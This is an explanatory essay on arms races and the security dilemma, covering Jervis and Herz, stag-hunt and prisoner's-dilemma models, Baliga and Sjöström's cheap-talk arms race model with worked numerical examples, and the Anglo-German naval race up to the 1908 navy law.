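# Arms races, escalation and the limits of good-faith negotiation

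## Security dilemma, arms race and good faith: the basic ideas

An arms race is a period in which rivals build up weapons or other capabilities faster than usual in response to each other. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation, up to and including war. Both are sometimes easy to explain, as when one government arms to take what another has and the other arms to stop it. They are harder to explain when every government would have preferred no race and no war, sincerely told the others so, and kept arming anyway. Political scientists have a few ideas about how that can happen, and most of them start from the fact that nobody enforces promises between states.

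### Promises without an enforcer

A government that breaks a treaty, unlike a citizen who breaks a contract, faces no court with police behind it. Theorists call this condition anarchy, by which they mean only that states have no common authority above them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described a consequence of anarchy: cooperation that benefits a state greatly if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. Because every government knows this, all of them can end up worse off than they need to be, even if they would all happily keep things as they are.

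A party negotiates in good faith if it would keep the deal as long as it expected the other side to keep it. A government can meet this modest standard and still refuse to disarm, because it does not trust the other side or does not believe that the other side trusts it.

A leader's sincerity today also does little to guarantee how the state will act later. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors or even themselves, because minds change, new people come to power and new opportunities arise. Even honest negotiators can face what theorists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

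In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut their trade and isolate their colonies. Unlike bars on a house's windows, which worry only burglars, such a navy alarms other governments even when it is built for protection.

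The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side with no higher unity over them. Each fears attack and acquires power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on", even if no group is malicious or mistaken.

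The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at nearly the same idea at about the same time, but he emphasized psychology. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), his "irreducible dilemma" was that leaders cannot enter into the "counter-fear" of the other side. They know they mean no harm and cannot see how anyone could think otherwise. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, reports that Butterfield saw no prospect of diplomats overcoming this.

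Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing that shows what Butterfield had in mind. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet guilt. But Jervis also reports that by the 1970s most American decision makers had come to think that Russia might fear an American attack, and he credits this change with helping to bring about détente, the easing of the Cold War in that decade. So it may be possible to reduce the dilemma a little more than Butterfield thought.

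### Two games, and what talk can do in each

Whether talks can help depends a good deal on what each side wants most. In the tables below, two states, A and B, must each choose whether to arm or hold back without seeing the other's choice. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's rank first.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
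| A arms | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by arming whether B holds back (A gets its first choice rather than its second) or arms (its third rather than its fourth). The same is true for B, so both arm and get their third choice, although both would have got their second if they had both held back.

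British planners reasoned in much this way in 1903, when the War Office was considering whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. In an army memorandum that Jervis cites, they reasoned that if only Britain built, it would gain an advantage; if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off; and if both built, Britain would have wasted its money but would otherwise be no worse off than before. They concluded that Britain should build. The memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side builds.

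The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's. A party of hunters can trap a stag, everyone's favourite meal, only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets the rabbit and leaves the rest with nothing. In this game, the best reply to restraint is restraint, so state A arms only if it expects state B to arm.

Diplomatic assurances are often cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cheap talk is useless because B will arm whatever it believes about A. In the stag hunt, B's choice depends on its beliefs, so if A can convince B that A will hold back, B will hold back too out of self-interest.

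Convincing B is still not easy. In the stag hunt table, even an A that has decided to arm would like B to hold back, since A then gets its second choice rather than its third. Such an A would offer the same assurances as an honest one, so negotiators look for costly signals. These are acts that a party with hostile plans would lose too much by imitating, such as scrapping the weapons an attack would need.

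How sure A must be that B will hold back depends on the payoffs. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to A, arming alone 8, a race 5, and holding back while B arms 0. Restraint gains A 2 points if B also holds back and loses it 5 if B arms, so A should hold back only if it thinks the chance of B's restraint is above 5 in 7, or about 71%. If an unarmed state risks conquest, so that the 0 becomes −15, the threshold rises to about 91%. Two governments can therefore both want restraint, both believe that the other probably wants it too, and still race, because neither is sure enough to risk holding back.

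Jervis thinks that this fear of being the one who held back is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. States that are hard to conquer can safely wait and see. American officials debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed, in effect, about the payoff in the table for holding back while the other side builds. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

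Verification, or checking that the other side keeps an agreement, changes each side's beliefs about the other rather than the payoffs. It relieves the immediate worry and gives warning of trouble, though even perfect inspection cannot reveal what a rival will want in ten years. Breaking one large deal into many small ones has a similar effect, since each act of cheating then gains little and does the victim little harm. Repetition also helps in the prisoner's dilemma, because two states that face the same choice repeatedly, with no known last round, each have future cooperation to lose. Jervis analyses the repeated game in much the same terms as the stag hunt, with each side willing to give up its power to cheat if the others gave up theirs.

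One should not rely too heavily on these tables. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem, and that theorists need better models of how to enforce agreements under anarchy. This criticism seems fair, since the tables leave out inspectors and third countries. They also assume that each side knows which game the other is playing. Real governments usually don't, and a rival with prisoner's-dilemma preferences has every reason to pretend that its preferences are those of a stag hunt.

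### Attack, defence and four possible worlds

Negotiators can do more because the security dilemma is not equally severe everywhere. Jervis argued that its severity depends largely on two variables.

One is the offence–defence balance. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. The balance affects both budgets and crises. As an invented example for budgets, suppose 50 cents of defence cancels a dollar of new offensive arms. A build-up of $100 million then draws a reply of $50 million, which draws one of $25 million, and the race dies out after about $200 million. If it takes $1.20 to cancel a dollar, every reply is larger than the move that provoked it and the race has no natural end.

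In a crisis, the most important factor is the first-strike advantage, which is how much better a side does by attacking first than by waiting to be attacked. When it is large, even a government that wants peace may launch a pre-emptive war, attacking because it believes the enemy is about to attack. In a preventive war, a government attacks because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. Bismarck once compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment.

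Jervis groups nuclear weapons with the cases in which defence has the advantage, although they seem to favour attack because hardly anything can stop them. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning that it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, can deter its rival over a wide range of rival force sizes, and neither side gains by striking first.

The other variable is whether offensive and defensive weapons differ visibly. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, an aggressor's purchases give warning, and arms negotiators have an obvious set of weapons to ban. Many people have doubted the distinction. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft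 missiles, which seem purely defensive, and aggressors such as Hitler have also built forts. Jervis accepts these objections but thinks the distinction is often usable, because forts cannot be used to invade another country. Most delegations at the interwar talks also agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

The two variables together give four situations:

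| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Most dangerous. States find safety only by menacing others; races are likely and crises tend to become wars | The dilemma exists but is milder. Peaceful states can often find levels of arms that suit them all |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Purchases of arms give warning | Safest. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

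Jervis thought that most of history belongs with the milder dilemma at the top right. Europe before 1914 came closest to the most dangerous of the four worlds, largely because its leaders believed that attack would win quickly. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. He argues that if the leaders had understood the technology they already had, they would have been in the safest world.

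His nuclear examples work the same way. If both sides rely on vulnerable land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads, each is tempted to fire first. If both rely on missile submarines that nobody can find, one side can build more without obliging the other to reply, because these submarines are not the main weapon against each other. Better methods of hunting them would restore the temptation to attack, although a peaceful state could then show its intentions by leaving its rival's submarines alone.

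Scholars disagree about whether the dilemma comes and goes like this. The political scientist Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, argues that anarchy never changes but the two variables do, and that the attractions of cooperation and the probability of war change with them. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, holds that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. He is a structural realist, which means that he explains what states do by the lack of any authority above them.

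The "always" is easier to accept than the "almost invariably". A dilemma could be permanent but usually mild, which is roughly how Jervis reads history. He notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. A defender of Rosato could reply that both were competing hard with Germany. That is true, but it still means that not every pair of great powers competes, and arms talks are usually between particular pairs. If Rosato is right, the negotiators' sincerity can make only a marginal difference to those talks. If Glaser is right, negotiators can sometimes bargain over the causes of the fear, such as which weapons each side deploys.

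### Spiral or deterrence?

In Booth and Wheeler's account, when a rival state starts building missiles, its neighbours have to decide what the build-up means and then how to respond. Two models of conflict imply opposite responses.

A spiral is a sequence in which each side arms or takes a harder line in response to the other, though neither wants conflict. In the spiral model, a rival builds missiles because it is afraid. Threats confirm its fears and lead it to build more, while reassurance can slow the spiral.

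The deterrence model assumes a different kind of rival. According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, this rival is bent on expansion, shares few interests with the defender and knows that the defender threatens nobody. It sees concessions as weakness, and weakness on one issue as weakness on all of them. On these assumptions, reassurance invites further demands, and only the prospect of resistance will stop the rival.

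Each policy does harm when the other model is the true one, because firmness makes an enemy of a frightened state and kindness helps an aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s understood spirals but applied the idea to the wrong state. Jervis writes that their view of how the First World War had begun disposed them to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. They followed a policy that would have suited a peaceful Germany and "helped destroy Europe".

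It is not obvious how to tell a frightened state from an aggressive one, because both often buy the same weapons and give the same assurances. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard advice is to deter China and Russia if they are "greedy" states, which want more than security, but that the solution "is not so simple" if they are insecure.

A state can also be both greedy and insecure, and Glaser objected in 1992 that the two models leave this case out. Concessions may make such a state greedier, while a build-up meant to stop it may make it more afraid. In his view, the need to reassure such a rival counts against offensive military doctrines but does not always rule them out. The defender therefore looks for arms that can stop an attack without threatening one, and whether any exist depends on the available technology.

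## A mathematical model: how suspicion starts a race and what talk can change

In a stag hunt, a state that is fairly confident of its rival's restraint may still arm, because being wrong would do so much harm. Its confidence ought to depend on what the rival thinks of it, which depends in turn on what it thinks of the rival, and so on. *Arms Races and Negotiations*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), works through this whole chain of beliefs. It finds that a very small suspicion can make a race certain even when both states would almost surely rather avoid one, and that free, unenforced messages can undo much of this effect.

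Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both states arm even though each calculates correctly and knows that the other does too.

### When a state arms

Two states, A and B, decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. A's payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −d |
| A arms | μ − c | −c |

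Here c is A's cost of arming, d is the loss from being the only state without the weapon, and μ (mu) is the gain from being the only state with it. B's payoffs have the same form. Both states know d and μ, but each knows only its own c.

The cost c is the weapon's price plus the value of whatever else the leader wanted to do with the money, minus any prestige or domestic support the weapon brings. A rival therefore cannot work it out from the price alone. A knows only how likely each value of B's cost is. Economists call each possible value a "type" and write F(c) for the probability that the cost is c or less.

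Now let p be the chance, in A's eyes, that B arms. If A arms, it pays c for certain and gains μ if B holds back, so it expects (1 − p)μ − c. If A holds back, it expects −pd. Arming is therefore at least as good whenever

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

A state whose cost is below μ arms even if it is certain its rival won't. Every other state is in a stag hunt and wants to do whatever its rival does. Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than any possible c, so even the most reluctant state would arm if it were sure its rival was arming. They are mostly interested in small values of μ, where hardly any states would arm regardless of what their rival does.

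### How a small suspicion spreads

These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper. Let d be 10, μ be 0.4, and c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only types with costs below 0.4 arm whatever happens, and they make up 5% of all types.

A knows this, so it must put the chance that B arms at 5% or more. With p at 0.05, the rule says that A should arm if its cost is below 0.88. That covers 11% of types. But B can reason in the same way about A, and A knows it, so p must be at least 0.11. The threshold then rises to about 1.46, which covers 18% of types. Continuing like this, the share of types that arm goes

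5%, 11%, 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82%, 100%.

These are steps in reasoning, not events over time, so two leaders who follow them will both arm at once, whatever their costs. Every type of leader, including the aggressive 5%, would have been better off if neither had armed, because each now pays its full cost of arming and gains no advantage over the other.

The race does not depend on the 5%. If only 0.05% of types always armed, it would take 28 steps instead of 9 to reach everybody, but it would still reach everybody. What matters is how the costs are spread out, and Baliga and Sjöström give the exact requirement. They call it the multiplier condition:

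F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c.

Suppose a state with cost c expects every type with a lower cost to arm. The chance that its rival arms is then F(c), and its expected loss from holding back is F(c)d. If that loss is at least as large as c, the state arms too, because arming also gives it some chance of gaining μ. If this is true of every type, fear of the rival leads every type to arm.

In the example, F(c)d is 1.25c, so the condition holds. It would fail if the costs ran from 0 to 12. Each extra percentage point of expected arming would then lead only another 0.8 points of types to arm, instead of 1.2. The sequence would settle with about 17% of types arming, and about 69% of the time neither state would arm.

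The condition also fails when states are fairly sure of each other's costs. If nearly all types had costs close to 5, a state with such a cost would have little reason to worry about the few with lower costs, and mutual restraint would be possible. Whether the distrust is mutual also matters. If both sides in the original example learned B's true cost but not A's, there would be an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own) where B holds back if its cost is above 0.88 and A holds back unless it is one of the 5%. About 85% of the time, neither side would arm.

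So the result requires both sides to be broadly ignorant of each other's motives. That seems to describe some rivalries fairly well and others poorly. An earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd had only two types of state, greedy ones and security seekers. Baliga and Sjöström point out that his model has no contagion, and that security seekers in it have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Their own result requires a continuous range of types, so that there is always a type slightly less aggressive than the last one to arm.

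### Why "I am peaceful" persuades nobody

Now suppose the two states can exchange cheap talk before they decide. Baliga and Sjöström consider an arms control treaty without an enforcer to be cheap talk too.

Saying "I am peaceful" does not stop the race. Every type, however aggressive, would like its rival to hold back, so if saying this made restraint any more likely, every type would say it. The message would then carry no information.

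Baliga and Sjöström prove that states cannot be sorted by having every type below some cost of arming say "hawk" and every type above it say "dove". A state that hears "hawk" will tend to arm in self-defence, so the toughest types would rather call themselves doves. If the messages did divide the types in this way, an arms race would be certain.

### Three groups and two messages

Their solution is to have the toughest and the mildest types send the same message, while the types in between send a different one.

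The mildest types have the highest costs of arming. They say "dove" and mean it, and one can call them sincere doves. The toughest types also say "dove" but arm anyway, so they are insincere doves. The types in between say "hawk". What follows depends on the pair of messages:

| | Rival says "dove" | Rival says "hawk" |
|---|---|---|
| State says "dove" | Sincere doves hold back, insincere doves arm | Both arm |
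| State says "hawk" | Both arm | Both hold back |

The strangest entry is at the bottom right, where two states that both say "hawk" hold back. The types that always arm never say "hawk", so when both states say it, each knows that the other is not one of those types. Each is then content to hold back if the other does.

A state that says "hawk" has to arm more often, but it always knows what its rival is about to do and can match it. A state that says "dove" makes its rival less likely to arm but has to guess what the rival will do. States of intermediate toughness value certainty about the rival most. The toughest don't need it because they will arm anyway, and the mildest would find it too expensive to arm so often.

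Two boundaries separate the groups. Call the lower one L, so that insincere doves have costs below L, and the upper one H, so that sincere doves have costs above H. A state exactly at a boundary must be indifferent between the two strategies on either side of it, which gives two equations:

[F(H) − F(L)] × L = [1 − F(H)] × μ

[1 − 2(F(H) − F(L))] × H = F(L) × d

The left side of the first equation is what a state at L gains by saying "hawk", since it need not arm if it meets another hawk. The right side is what it gains by saying "dove" and then arming, since it sometimes gets ahead of a sincere dove. The second equation does the same for a state at H, which must choose between saying "hawk" and being a sincere dove.

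A third equation finds the cost, M, at which a state that has said and heard "dove" is indifferent between arming and holding back:

[1 − F(H)] × (μ − M) − F(L) × M = −F(L) × d

For the example with d = 10 and μ = 0.4, the solution is L ≈ 1.52, M ≈ 2.60 and H ≈ 2.87. About 19% of types are insincere doves, 17% are hawks and 64% are sincere doves.

No state can lower its expected loss by switching strategies. The next table gives three states' expected losses under each strategy, so smaller numbers are better.

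| Cost of arming | Say "hawk" | Say "dove", then arm | Say "dove" and mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 2.07 |
| 2.2 | 1.83 | 1.94 | 2.27 |
| 6 | 4.99 | 5.74 | 2.91 |

Each of the three does best with its own group's strategy, and does better than it would without talk, when it would lose its cost of arming.

Talk stops the contagion by separating out the types that would spread it. After two "dove" messages, a state puts the chance that its rival will arm at 23%, which is the share of insincere doves among all those who say "dove". At that level of risk, arming is the better choice for any state with a cost below 2.60. Before the messages, there were plenty of types with costs between 1.52 and 2.60, and their arming would have frightened types with slightly higher costs into arming too. But those types have said "hawk", so after two "dove" messages neither state can be one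 of them. The next type up has a cost of 2.87, which is above the threshold, so it prefers to risk not arming.

### How much peace talk buys

The chance that neither state arms is zero without messages. In the example, messages raise it to about 44%, and it rises further as born aggressors become rarer. The other columns below show the results when μ is lowered to 0.04 and 0.004 and everything else stays the same.

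| | 5% always arm | 0.5% always arm | 0.05% always arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 44% | 73% | 90% |
| Only one arms | 24% | 19% | 8% |
| Both arm | 32% | 9% | 2% |
| Share of "doves" who arm even after hearing "dove" | 23% | 11% | 4% |

The figures are rounded. Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem is that if the types that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of a race is as close to zero as one likes. In this example, that chance approaches zero rather slowly. Making aggressors a hundred times rarer cuts the share of false doves only from 23% to 4%.

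Few of those false doves are aggressors. In the first column, 19% of types are insincere doves, but only 5% would arm against a rival they knew to be holding back. The other 14% would keep a deal if they were sure the other side would, so they negotiate in good faith by the usual definition. They still say "dove" and arm because they are not sure of the other side and arming costs them little. A state that catches its rival arming after friendly talks should therefore be slow to conclude that the rival was always bent on domination.

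Talk can reduce the danger in this model, but it need not. Any game with free messages also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores them, and in this model that makes a race certain. The example also has a second three-group equilibrium, with different boundaries, in which neither side arms about 44.5% of the time, close to the figure for the first. But as aggressors become rarer, the figure for the second rises only towards 50%, so two governments could talk sincerely and informatively and still end up in the worse of the two equilibria.

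The states also need a shared code in which two hostile messages mean that both can relax, and it is hard to picture real governments agreeing on that. Baliga and Sjöström offer Ronald Reagan as an example of a hawk, since he denounced the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. The example fits only partly at best, because in the model a hawk gets restraint only from another hawk.

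### An insincere dove: the naval agreement of 1935

Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is more convincing. In 1935 Britain and Germany signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. In their account, which draws on Henry Kissinger and the historian Gordon Craig, the British knew that Hitler's true strength was hard to assess but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler signed treaties that he did not intend to respect, and he later renounced this one. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was well armed.

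In the model's terms, Britain was a sincere dove facing an insincere one. Baliga and Sjöström also treat Churchill's offer of a naval holiday before the First World War as a sincere message, but that time the Germans responded as hawks.

The British were not necessarily foolish to take the chance. A sincere dove in the example knows that 23% of the "doves" it meets will betray it, but it still does best to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström also argue that no arrangement of messages could prevent such betrayals. The types that always arm would never send a message that revealed their type, so unless a race is certain, they must sometimes arm while the other side holds back.

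But the case for trusting Hitler depends on the odds the British faced in 1935, which the paper does not estimate. Hindsight also makes it easy to sort leaders into sincere and insincere doves. And the model allows only arming or not arming, while the agreement set a ratio between two fleets.

### When talk cannot help

Talk works in the model because most states would prefer to hold back if their rivals did. As μ grows, fewer states have this preference, and the game comes closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheap talk is useless.

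Two rivals could abruptly lose the benefit of their talks after only a slight rise in the temptation to get ahead. In the example, the three-group equilibrium disappears once the share of types that always arm passes about 7.6%, when more than nine types in ten still want mutual restraint. Just below that level, both sides refrain from arming about 40% of the time.

This matters most for decisions about war. Baliga and Sjöström built their model on Thomas Schelling's account of how two sides can each come to attack for fear of being attacked. The same payoffs can describe a choice between attacking and waiting, with μ as the gain from attacking an opponent who waits. If the first-strike advantage is large, μ is large and the true game is probably a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström say their results on communication are then irrelevant. They add that talk also cannot solve the problem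 if the danger comes from false alarms in a warning system.

### Provocateurs and voters

So far, only the two states have communicated. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a third party speaks instead of them. He is an extremist in country A who wants A to take a hard line, knows how its leader thinks, and can only make a public statement. Everyone knows what he wants, but they may still take his statement into account.

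They can't, because the extremist's choice of when to speak reveals something about A's leader. If the leader is going to arm anyway, or would never arm, a provocation angers B for no benefit. The extremist speaks up when the leader is wavering and would arm if B seemed about to. So when B hears a provocation, it correctly expects A to arm and arms too, which makes A arm.

His silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is not one of the waverers, many of whom would have held back without the extremist. That leaves the very mild and the fairly aggressive, and the fairly aggressive now make up a larger share of the possible leaders.

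This model needs some types that never arm. In the version of the earlier example with costs from 0 to 12, these are the types with costs above 10. Both sides refrain from arming 69% of the time without an extremist, but only about 15% of the time with one. The extremist provokes only about 26% of the time. The rest of the time, B hears nothing and estimates the chance that A will arm at about 60%, compared with 17% if there were no extremist.

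Talk between the rivals helps because it removes the tougher middling types from the pool of possible opponents. The extremist does harm by removing the milder ones. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001 worked somewhat like this. They say militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency carried it out while President Musharraf was trying to suppress militant groups. India mobilised, and Musharraf moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

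The two leaders could in principle agree to disregard such acts. But leaders would want the other side to stay calm whatever they themselves were planning, so an appeal for calm proves nothing about their intentions. A leader who does not react may also look weak at home. Surprisingly, having an extremist on each side is not necessarily worse than having one on only one side, because the second extremist reveals information about B that can make A harder to provoke.

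Citizens can also push leaders toward peace or aggression. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes an extension of the model in which a leader needs support at home. A leader who answers to the typical voter loses office if he attacks a peaceful rival or is soft on an aggressive one. Two full democracies therefore tend to keep the peace with each other, but a democracy reacts more aggressively than a dictatorship when threats from abroad increase. The worst regime for peace is one whose leader loses office only if he holds back while the rival does not, because he can never lose office for being aggressive.

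### Playing more than once

The model has a single round, but real rivals face the choice repeatedly. Balsgaard's doctoral thesis, *Arms Races and War* (2016), repeats the same game indefinitely. If a state arms in any round, its rival arms in every later round, unless the rival is a pacifist that never arms. In this version, states also fear starting a race that would not otherwise have happened.

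This new fear can sharply reduce arming. If costs are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with μ at 0.05 and d at 0.8, then 5% of types would arm against an unarmed rival and 20% are pacifists. In a single round, 20% of types arm. If the game repeats and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before it, only about 1.5% arm at the start, so even most of the would-be aggressors do not arm then. Balsgaard offers this as one explanation of why so few states acquired nuclear weapons after 1945.

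He also found that pacifists have opposite effects in the two games. Lowering d to 0.6 makes 40% of types pacifists. In the single round, arming then falls from 20% to 11%, because players have less to fear. In the repeated game, early arming rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, because an aggressor is more likely to meet somebody who will never retaliate. Balsgaard takes this as a warning against promising never to arm whatever others do.

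His optimism depends on some demanding assumptions, however. States must care a good deal about the future, they must notice at once when a rival has armed, and the punishment must never end. A government that could build in secret for several years would have less to fear from setting off a race.

### What a mediator can add

Baliga and Sjöström left open whether a mediator could make peace when direct talk fails. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to want a mediator that concerns what states do before talks begin. In its model, two states dispute a prize, and each secretly decides whether to arm before they meet. If they then talk directly, they can compare strengths and settle more often. But the only thing that discourages a state from arming is the risk of war with another armed state, so more states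 arm when talks reduce that risk.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 1, war destroys a fifth of it, an armed side beats an unarmed one nine times in ten, and arming costs 0.16. Without talks, 60% of states arm, and war breaks out whenever two armed states meet, which is 36% of the time. Now suppose talks let two armed states settle one time in ten. An armed state must still face a 60% risk of war, because at any lower risk every state would do better to arm. The share that arms therefore rises to about 67%, and war breaks out 40% of the time.

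With the best possible mediator, about 55% of states arm and war breaks out 27% of the time. The mediator succeeds by keeping secrets. Each side reports its strength in private, and the mediator sometimes proposes an equal split to a strong side without telling it that the other side is weak. A state then loses less by admitting weakness and gains less by becoming strong. The mediator must also be able to walk out when both sides claim to be strong, because otherwise every weak state would claim to be strong.

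Meirowitz and colleagues prove that direct talks backfire when the cost of arming is neither very low nor very high, so their result does not mean that talks generally cause wars. They also report earlier work in which a mediator adds nothing when each side's only secret is its own cost of war. The secret in the 2004 arms race model is fairly similar, since each side knows only its own cost of arming, so it is not clear that a mediator would improve on direct talks between doves and hawks.

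### When doubt keeps the peace

Baliga and Sjöström describe a case in which letting inspectors in to remove suspicion would make things worse. A powerful state is deciding whether to attack a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction. If the powerful state is fearful, it attacks when it thinks the weapons probably exist; if it is greedy, it attacks when it thinks they probably don't. The small state does not know which type it faces.

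Suppose a fearful state attacks a small state if the chance that the small state has weapons is above 60%, and a greedy state attacks if that chance is below 30%. If the small state runs a weapons programme with a 40% chance of success and never reveals the result, it is safe from both. Compulsory inspections put it in danger whatever they find, because the fearful state attacks if they prove it has weapons and the greedy state attacks if they prove it has none.

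This depends on real doubt about what the powerful state wants. If everyone knows it is only afraid, an unarmed state should invite inspectors. A small state has to decide whether its rival is frightened or greedy before it can know whether openness will protect it.

### Why a private threat can inform

All these models treat messages between adversaries as suspect, and many scholars have concluded that private diplomacy between them conveys very little. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues that private threats can convey more. In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Germany had spent nothing and moved no troops, yet from then on Russia expected it to support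 Austria.

Trager explains that the reply was credible because it was risky. A state that receives a threat can give in or stand firm, but it can also find new allies, build weapons or strike first. Germany knew that even a veiled threat might drive Russia into an alliance with France, which was hostile to Germany. Russia could work out that Germany would not have run that risk over something it cared little about. Threats do sometimes have such consequences. After Austria threatened Russia during the Crimean War, Russia colluded with France and Sardinia to strip Austria of northern Italy.

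The same logic applies to the message "hawk" in the 2004 model. Saying "hawk" makes a state's rival more likely to arm, so the toughest types avoid it, and it gives the rival definite information. Saying "dove" provokes nobody but is only partly believable. Adversaries may therefore find it easier to convince each other of their resolve than of their restraint, which is one reason reassurance often has to be costly.

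Being able to make believable threats does not always prevent war. Trager shows that a determined state may keep quiet and act like one that doesn't much care, because a threat would give its rival time to prepare. Sometimes the rival would have conceded if it had known how determined the state was, so a private message would have prevented the war.

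## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898–1914

In the models above, most states would prefer that nobody armed. In the Anglo-German naval race, the best-known arms race before the nuclear age, Britain's government and some German ministers shared that preference, but the admiral who ran the German programme probably did not. The race therefore shows how suspicion contributes to an arms race, and also how little sincere talks can achieve when an influential person on one side prefers the race.

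### The first German navy laws

In the 1890s Britain tried to keep a navy as large as the next two largest navies combined. By 1900 Britain got 58% of its calories from overseas, so losing control of the sea could have meant hunger. Germany had a large army and growing overseas trade, and its leaders feared that Britain could keep Germany from becoming a world power.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took charge of the Imperial Naval Office in 1897, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. As Bönker (2015) explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, Tirpitz thought that such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal. Even if Britain won, he reasoned, it would lose so many ships that France or Russia could defeat the rest of its fleet. He expected the British to make concessions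 rather than run that risk.

In 1898 the German parliament passed the first navy law, which provided for 19 battleships, 7 of them new. A second law in June 1900 raised the total to 38. It passed easily because British cruisers had recently stopped German mail steamers off Africa. Tirpitz avoided a yearly argument over money by fixing the numbers in law, but he also made it harder for any later chancellor to offer Britain fewer ships.

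The fleet would take until 1917 to complete, and until then it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. The programme was meant to make Germany safer, but it led German leaders to fear that the British would destroy the fleet before it was finished, as they had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. In December 1904 the German ambassador to London had to assure the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, that Britain did not intend to start a war.

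Britain reacted more slowly than one might expect. Lord Selborne, the minister for the navy, told the cabinet in 1902 that the German fleet looked designed for a possible war with Britain. But Bönker finds that worries about France, Russia and money shaped British building until well after 1906. Britain settled its differences with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, Tirpitz had hoped that the fleet would make Germany an attractive ally for Britain. He had also counted on the French and Russian navies to threaten a weakened Britain, but both countries were now Britain's friends, and Japan had destroyed most of the Russian navy.

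### HMS Dreadnought and the scare of 1909

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns. The naval annual *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. The Admiralty wanted to keep its technical lead, but the new ship made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had many more of them than Germany. Rivals could now start again from a position much closer to equality. Other navies might well have built a similar ship soon anyway, so it is hard to say how much Britain lost by going first.

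In the autumn of 1905, Tirpitz decided to build the new type of ship without consulting the chancellor, the foreign ministry or the treasury. He believed that the British would regret their expensive ships once they saw that Germany would not give way. A 1906 law set the building rate at three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised it to four a year for the next four years.

In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed to slow British shipbuilding by starting only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser the following year. This suited the Liberal government, which wanted the money for social reform. The German law of 1908 passed about three months later. Tirpitz had assured the Kaiser that the law looked as "small and harmless as possible", but it ended the British plan to cut back.

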